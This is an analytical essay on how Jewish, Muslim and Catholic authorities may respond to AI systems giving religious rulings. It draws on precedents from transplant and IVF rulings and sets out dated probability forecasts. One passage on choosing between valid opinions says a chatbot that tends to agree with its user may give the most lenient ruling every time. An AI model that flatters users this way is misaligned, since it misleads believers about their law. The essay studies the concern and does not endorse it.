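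AI systems are harder to test on new questions, because there is no agreed answer to check against. Broyde, a law professor and former director of an American rabbinical court, starts *AI and Jewish Law* with one such question, whether a man in a same-sex relationship may give the priestly blessing in synagogue. He had concluded elsewhere that such a man may. Almost nobody had written about the question directly, so a system could not simply look up the answer.

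### Which objections would survive a perfect score

The objection that AI systems make factual errors is the easiest to test, and it weakens as models improve. A fair test would also put the same questions to ordinary muftis and rabbis, who make mistakes too.

One objection is that an AI system does not know the person asking. A better exam score would not meet this objection, but a longer conversation might, because a chatbot can ask about illness, money or family before answering, and people sometimes tell it things they would hide from their rabbi. Many human rulings also come from scholars who have never met the questioner, including the answers on fatwa offices' websites. The objection is stronger when the rabbi knows the community. David Bashevkin, who interviewed the HalachaBench engineers on the podcast 18Forty, argued that a halakhic decision grows out of a dialogue with the community.

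**Choosing between valid opinions.** Accuracy cannot settle which opinion a system should give when several are right. Abdelaal and colleagues included 800 questions in which each of the four options was the correct ruling of a different Sunni school. A model with no preference would choose each school about a quarter of the time, but different models favoured different schools. A Maliki who does not notice this may end up following Hanbali rules. He could prevent this by naming his school, but that would not help when jurists within the school disagree. A system that tends to agree with its user may also give him the most lenient opinion every time, and jurists have long warned against choosing opinions this way.

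Harel expects a posek to have received a tradition from his own teachers, and Muslim scholars traditionally receive permission to teach from theirs. If this chain of teachers exists to pass on skills that books do not contain, an AI system could in principle show that it has those skills. But if it exists to show who vouches for a scholar, a recognised authority would have to vouch for the system, however well it did on tests.

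A hadith places the sin of an ignorant fatwa on the person who gave it. A chatbot cannot bear sin, so the blame would have to fall on the user, the company or nobody. The 18Forty podcast also asked Zach Fish, who runs the company Sofer.ai, and Rabbi Aryeh Klapper about the makers' responsibility. Higher accuracy would make the problem rarer but would not solve it. Having a scholar sign each answer would solve it, provided that he really checks them. Harel asks what remains of a posek's work if he only passes on what the machine produced.

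**Moral standing.** Harel said, "Even when AI no longer lies, it will not have reverence for Heaven." He feels fear when people bring him questions, in case he misleads them, and he does not think a chatbot's apology for a mistake is humility. He regards reverence, humility and God's help as part of what a ruling is, so his objection would stand however accurate the system became. If fear mattered only because it makes a rabbi careful, an equally careful system would do as well.

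Whether an AI system is accurate therefore settles only the first objection. The others concern what a scholar contributes beyond information, and believers who see a ruling as information about God's law will find most of them less persuasive than Harel does.

### The authorities' interest in their own role

Muftis and rabbis have a conflict of interest in deciding whether AI may give religious rulings. If people take their questions to a chatbot, these authorities lose influence, and some state fatwa offices lose part of their purpose. In the brain death disputes, critics suspected transplant surgeons of a similar conflict of interest.

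The interest is explicit in the Istanbul declaration. Before it turns to AI, it blames information technology for pushing Muslim societies into confusion over fatwas and urges fatwa institutions to become more visible and effective online. At the opening, the head of the Diyanet, Safi Arpaguş, had called for a trustworthy digital platform, according to Haberler's *Diyanet Başkanı Arpaguş, fetva karmaşasına karşı dijital platform çağrısı yaptı* (2026). He said that uncontrolled digital media were polluting religious knowledge, as Sabah's *Dijital kontrolsüzlük dini bilgiyi kirletiyor* (2026) also reported.

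Official bodies say much the same about human competitors. In July 2026 the fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates told the public to seek rulings only from state institutions, not from social media, anonymous accounts or unlicensed individuals. The council said this would protect the country as well as individuals (Ata 2026, *Seeking a fatwa?*). The statement did not mention AI, which suggests that part of the objection to chatbots predates them and concerns who may issue a fatwa at all.

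Authorities are more relaxed about machines they control. Israel's Military Rabbinate has built a chatbot for soldiers called Ravbot. It draws only on the Rabbinate's publications and other official army sources, and it ends every answer by telling the soldier to consult his unit's rabbi or a hotline. A reporter tried it for Ynetnews' *We tested the IDF’s new AI rabbi on Jewish law*. It told him that its database did not cover shaking a woman's hand, but it gave detailed instructions for a soldier alone in an armoured vehicle with a sleeping female paramedic.

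Ravbot meets the objection about accountability better than a commercial chatbot does, because a named institution takes responsibility for the texts and a rabbi is available. It can still make mistakes. Asked about food that a cook had deliberately heated on the Sabbath, it answered that other soldiers could eat it after the Sabbath, then cited an army directive to throw the food away. A rabbi would probably have explained that the first rule came from halakha and the second from the army.

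*Yapay Zekâ Teknolojilerinin Fetva Hizmetlerine Potansiyel Katkıları* (Çelik, 2025) considers what AI could contribute to the fatwa service of Turkey's Diyanet. The Istanbul declaration allows for such contributions because it permits AI as a research tool. The authorities' self-interest does not make their arguments wrong, and Harel's admission that he uses AI almost daily counts in his favour. But an authority that warns the public about errors could show that errors are its real concern by having its own scholars and several AI systems answer the same questions, letting outside jurists mark the answers without knowing who wrote them, and publishing both sets of mistakes.

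## What the medical record predicts for AI

In the medical cases, it was easier to predict what an authority would decide than when it would decide. The forecasts below therefore have higher probabilities if they depend only on the content of a ruling than if they also require an authority to act by a certain date. The percentages are judgements, because there are too few medical cases to calculate them from.

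In the table, "main authority" means the pope and the Vatican's doctrinal office, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, the Muslim World League council in Mecca, or the Chief Rabbinate of Israel.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A Muslim council (Jeddah or Mecca) or the Chief Rabbinate rules that doctors may use AI if a person stays responsible | End of 2029 | 60% |
| The International Islamic Fiqh Academy refuses to let AI systems have legal personality | End of 2029 | 80%, if it rules at all |
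| No main authority accepts a sacrament, testimony or religious ruling that comes from an AI system alone | End of 2031 | 90% |
| The Jeddah or Mecca council condemns weapons that select and kill people without a human decision | End of 2029 | 35% |
| No main authority teaches that an AI system is conscious or may be | End of 2036 | 85% |
| A Haredi authority that banned AI approves a product that can hold a conversation | End of 2029 | 65% |
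| A state other than Vatican City adopts a binding rule on AI that rests on a religious ruling | End of 2029 | 45% |
| At least a quarter of Muslim chatbot users have followed a chatbot's answer on Islamic law without asking a scholar | End of 2029 | 65%, if a suitable survey appears |

Events count from 5 December 2026. Any decision on AI that the Academy's council took at its session in Putrajaya, Malaysia, which closed on 3 December, also counts. Ali reported that the closing session reviewed its resolutions and heard a "Putrajaya Declaration" on current intellectual issues, but his account does not describe a decision on AI. The text of any such decision may be slow to appear, since the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's English page for Resolution 258, its 2025 ruling on AI, is dated more than six months after the vote.

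### Who answers for the machine

**Medical AI.** Religious authorities accepted brain death and IVF more readily when they could identify who would be responsible for a mistake. The Muslim World League council, for example, wanted three specialists to agree before doctors removed a ventilator. Medical AI fits this pattern easily. *Antiqua et Nova* reserves treatment decisions for people, and the papers for the Academy's Doha session held people liable for a diagnostic program's errors.

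If a Muslim council or the Chief Rabbinate rules on medical AI, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the ruling will allow it with a human responsible. The overall chance of such a ruling is only 60 per cent because nobody has to wait for one, so it may never come. Hadassah's surgeons waited for the rabbis' answer, but hospitals already use diagnostic programs without asking. The forecast is right if a published ruling mentions AI in diagnosis or treatment, allows it, and requires a person to make the decision or answer for it. Otherwise it is wrong, including if no ruling comes.

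**Legal personality.** The councils rejected every form of IVF that left a child's parentage in doubt, and when a machine causes harm, they are likely to insist similarly that an identifiable human pay for it. Most of the Doha papers that discussed the question used this reasoning. Leo XIV expressed a similar concern in October 2026, when he warned that rights for AI would obscure human responsibility, though his warning carries no weight in Islamic law.

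The Academy has asked for a study of whether an AI system can hold rights and duties of its own. After similar requests, it ruled on brain death and IVF at the following session, but not on genetics. Its next session is due in Rabat in 2027. There is perhaps a 60 per cent chance of a ruling by the end of 2029, and so a slightly less than even chance of a refusal by then. The forecast of a refusal is right if the resolution denies that AI systems can hold such rights and duties, even if it lets software conclude contracts in its owner's name. It is wrong if the council grants even a limited capacity, as one Malaysian jurist suggested in Doha. If the council postpones the question again, the forecast is neither right nor wrong.

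### Acts that only a person can perform

The Catholic Church's doctrinal office allowed medicine to assist the marital act but not to replace it. Muslim scholars now draw much the same distinction for fatwas. Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* accepts AI as a research aid but holds that it must "never assume the authoritative function of a mufti". The fatwa boards that met in Istanbul in November 2026 took the same view, according to Haberler's *Diyanet'in fetva toplantısı sonuç bildirgesinde yapay zeka uyarısı yer aldı* (2026).

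The forecast is safest for sacraments and testimony. Canon law reserves absolution to priests, and Islamic and Jewish law both set conditions for witnesses that assume a responsible human adult. The forecast is weakest for rulings, because religious offices have already automated some of the work. *Chat GPMufti*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, recounts that Dubai's Islamic affairs department set up a "Virtual Ifta'" service in 2019 and that Egypt announced an AI-enhanced fatwa system in January 2020. It describes the success of these projects and a similar Iranian effort as mixed.

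The forecast would be wrong if a main authority recognised a new ruling that no scholar had read. A system that retrieves answers scholars have already approved would not make it wrong. A state fatwa office will probably be the first to recognise a new ruling that no scholar has read, but these offices are not on the list of main authorities.

**Autonomous weapons.** The *Catechism* never allows a transplant that directly causes a death, even to save other lives. Popes have applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets, and Daniel Nevins's 2019 responsum did so for Conservative Jews. The Muslim councils have not done this. The Academy left weapons out of Resolution 258, although its jurists do comment on wars. Ali reported that in Putrajaya they issued one statement on Israel's actions against the Palestinians and another on repeated attacks on Saudi Arabia.

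Statements like those condemn an opponent, but a rule against a kind of weapon would also restrict the Academy's own member states. Some of them, such as Turkey and Iran, build armed drones, and member states nominate most of the voting jurists. This is the main reason the probability is only 35 per cent. The forecast is right if either Muslim council adopts a resolution that rejects weapons able to select and kill people without a human decision. A general call for ethics in war does not count.

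**Consciousness.** The dispute over brain death continues 40 years after the rulings of 1986, because doctors could describe the state of the brain but could not decide which facts amount to death. Machine consciousness raises the same problem and is harder, because scientists have no agreed way to measure it. A dispute about it could easily last as long, but nobody could check that prediction before the 2060s.

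For now, the main authorities hardly disagree about AI's moral status. *Antiqua et Nova* reserves moral agency to human beings. Ashaari and colleagues, who reviewed the Doha papers, hold that even a general AI would have no soul. Better models alone will not change either view. A nearer-term test is whether this agreement holds until the end of 2036.

One argument from medicine could weaken this forecast. Pius XII told doctors to presume, in doubtful cases, that the patient is alive. A believer might ask why the same caution should not protect a machine that may be conscious. The authorities can reasonably answer that the patient was certainly alive before the injury, so whoever says that life has ended must prove it. Nobody has shown that any AI system was ever conscious, so whoever says that one is must prove that too. This answer would be harder to defend if most scientists who study consciousness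 came to think that some system probably has it. The probability is 85 per cent and not higher because AI could change a lot in ten years. The forecast is wrong if a main authority, and not just an individual theologian, officially teaches that an AI system is conscious, or that people must treat one with care because it may be.

### What communities, states and users will do

**Haredi bans.** Haredi Jews often dealt with a risky medical technology by supervising it. Dor Yeshorim offered genetic testing in a way that protected people's marriage prospects, and the Puah Institute put observers in fertility laboratories. Haredi responses to the internet also moved from calls for a total ban to filters and approved phones. Spiriton quotes a member of a very conservative community whose yeshiva head now distinguishes between going online to earn a living and going online to shop. A similar shift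 has begun with AI, since Gur already allows some supervised tools that only produce an output.

The remaining step is to approve conversational AI, which Gur's rabbis forbid even for work. This is the hardest step because their main complaint was that people had found a friend in the machine. But bookkeepers and designers need conversational tools most. The forecast is right if a group that has banned AI, or a body that supervises technology for it, gives written approval to a product that answers free-form questions. It is wrong if approvals stay limited to tools such as image generators. If the forecast fails, the most likely reason is that rabbis stop enforcing the ban without approving anything.

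**State law.** Parliaments have been slow to adopt religious rulings on medicine. Israel's parliament took 22 years to enact the conditions that the Chief Rabbinate set for brain death in 1986. Iran's was quicker, but still took about four years to pass a law on embryo donation after Khamenei's fatwa on infertility.

Malaysia could move faster, because a gazetted fatwa already binds Muslims in its Federal Territories. Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told the jurists in Putrajaya that political leaders alone should not decide how to use new technology, and that the Quran and the Prophet's example must guide the decision, Astro Awani reported. He said genome editing and artificial wombs in particular need careful legal study. His opening speech did not commit his government to anything. The forecast is right if any state except Vatican City adopts a statute, regulation or gazetted fatwa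 on AI that names a religious ruling as a basis. Charters of principles do not count.

**Ordinary users.** Medical rulings had a measurable effect where a religious body controlled a hospital, and a much less certain one on private conduct.

A survey of at least 500 Muslim adults who use chatbots, in any country, could test this for AI. Researchers should ask whether respondents have acted on a chatbot's answer about Islamic law without consulting a scholar. Asking only whether they have put religious questions to a chatbot would not be enough, because the Istanbul declaration allows Muslims to use AI for research. The forecast is right only if at least a quarter say they have acted on an answer this way.

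There is little evidence so far. Better data may come from *Between the Visible*, an Open University of Israel project on how Arab citizens of Israel respond to religious advice from AI. The researchers will study "fake empathy", their term for polite and caring phrases with no sign of responsibility or religious intention behind them. They want to know whether users notice what is missing, whether accuracy makes up for it, and whether groups such as women or the young are more likely to choose AI over a mufti.

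### Five ways in which AI is unlike medicine

These forecasts assume that authorities and believers will treat AI much as they treated transplants and IVF. AI differs from those technologies in at least five ways, most of which weaken religious influence.

The largest difference between AI and the medical technologies is probably access. A couple cannot perform IVF at home, so when a ruling persuaded Egypt's clinics not to offer donor eggs, patients could not get them there, whatever they thought of the ruling. Surgeons, hospitals and licensing boards controlled access to every medical technology that the three traditions debated. Anyone with a phone can consult an AI system, even without an internet connection. This reduces religious influence considerably, but some gatekeepers remain, such as the companies that filter the internet for Haredi customers and the hospitals and schools that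 choose their own software.

AI also serves almost every purpose. In the 1980s the councils could list seven methods of artificial conception and rule on each, but no council could list every use of AI, and the six conditions set in Doha were too general for anyone to check compliance. So far this has also reduced the councils' influence. Narrow questions are more promising. The National's opinion piece *The Muslim world should develop halal AI ecosystems* (2025) points out that Islamic banks have trouble using credit-scoring models trained on lending at interest. The banks' own boards of jurists could rule on using such models, and an auditor could check whether the banks followed the ruling.

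The third difference is speed. Companies replaced their leading AI models several times in the nearly 19 months between the close of the Academy's Doha session on 8 May 2025 (International Islamic Fiqh Academy, *Council of the Academy Concludes its 26th Session*, 2025) and the opening in Putrajaya. The tests for brain death, by contrast, changed little in a decade. The jurists have good reason to be slow. Ghaly explains that scholars want to investigate a case without precedent from many sides before anyone issues a fatwa on it, to keep the risk of error low. At the Putrajaya opening, Abdullah Saleh Kamel, who chairs a forum on Islamic economics, called for the Academy to become financially and administratively self-sustaining so that it could keep pace with new issues, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

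More money might pay for more frequent sessions, but a council still could not keep up with monthly releases of AI models. A ruling based on what AI cannot do may be out of date before the Academy publishes it, which reduces its influence. The pace of releases has little effect on rulings about human responsibility, such as one that makes the owner pay for damage, because these can still apply however many new models come out.

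The fourth difference could increase religious influence. Doctors approached religious authorities because they needed permission, or at least cooperation. AI companies do not need permission, yet some seek out clergy. At the Vatican's presentation of Leo's encyclical, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said of the moral questions about AI, "These are not questions a lab can answer". *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) quotes him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thinks ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. Clergy also discuss AI among themselves, sometimes in private. *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons* (Pho, 2026) describes one closed meeting at the University of San Francisco, a Jesuit institution.

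If a company built a tradition's advice into its model, that advice would reach more people than most fatwas do. But an average can't represent traditions that contradict each other. On donated eggs, for example, authorities range from forbidding their use to allowing it under certain conditions, and any average of these rulings would be one that no authority gave. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan whom Fauria interviewed, argues that religious principles can't be separated from the way people live, and that a company that tries to separate them will favour some traditions and distort others. Companies could reduce the problem by having the model ask which tradition the user follows, but they would still decide whose account of that tradition to use.

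Finally, AI competes with the religious authorities because, unlike a ventilator, it can answer questions about religious law. Binyamin Chuta, a Sephardi rabbi, told Spiriton that AI systems now produce a lot of nonsense but will become more dangerous as they improve. He said a chatbot shows its users every opinion and they pick the easiest one, so even a system that never made a mistake would be a rabbi who permits everything. In *Who Controls the Fatwa in the AI Age?*, Mohammad Taha Ali, a postgraduate student in New Delhi, thinks that influence may pass from the scholar who writes a fatwa to the platform that delivers it, without the platform's owners ever claiming religious authority.

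This lowers the influence of local rabbis and muftis, because people take questions to AI instead of to them. It may increase the influence of large institutions that can run their own systems. According to CSIS, the seminary in Qom, the largest in the Shia world, has entered a partnership with the city's leading AI research centre. Impostors may also help these institutions, because believers who have been fooled have a reason to prefer a source that a known body vouches for. Spiriton mentions a Rabbi Menachem Goldberg who gave Torah lessons online and sold digital guides, until it emerged that unknown people had created him with AI.

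### Do rulings follow believers or lead them?

Published arguments about religion and new technology tend to be either that religious bodies mostly give formal approval to what believers already do, or that they set limits that later become part of laws and products.

Plenty of evidence supports the first reading. Authorities approved transplants and IVF only after doctors had shown that they worked, and even some strict Haredi leaders have given up on banning the internet. The Academy's secretary general said in September 2026 that great transformations can only be managed, not stopped, according to a headline in the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. The National's article calls for a council of scholars, technologists and ethicists to issue fatwas on AI, citing the rulings on IVF and transplants as precedents. The council's stated aim would be to speed up innovation responsibly, so it would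 rarely forbid uses of AI.

*Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation in North America, defends the second reading. It argues that Islamic ethics should judge and shape the form AI takes in advance, as well as limit the harm afterwards. But it also treats the adoption of AI as inevitable, and so accepts the first reading's main point.

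The medical record suggests that each reading explains something different. Ratification explains why a technology is accepted, but not the form it then takes. If Sunni councils had followed demand, they would have allowed donor eggs, which would have helped many infertile couples. They have refused for four decades, and clinics in Egypt complied. In Israel, the Knesset put rabbis on the committee that accredits doctors, which the doctors would not have chosen. In both cases, someone with power over the technology enforced the limit, the clinics in Egypt and the Knesset in Israel.

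The companies that build AI models are the nearest equivalent of the clinics. They could follow a religious limit at little cost, for instance by having a chatbot name the school of law behind each answer or refer the user to a mufti when the answer depends on personal circumstances. But no company needs a fatwa board's approval, and a competitor could offer the same answers without the referral.

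Neither reading allows for a third outcome, in which the authority keeps its rule and many believers ignore it, as happened with IVF among American Catholics. The same will probably happen with fatwas from chatbots. The forecast probability is 90 per cent that no main authority will accept them and 65 per cent that many Muslims will follow them anyway. If both forecasts prove right, the ruling will have changed neither the product nor most people's conduct, and a mufti who wants to know what his community believes will have to find out what chatbots have told them.
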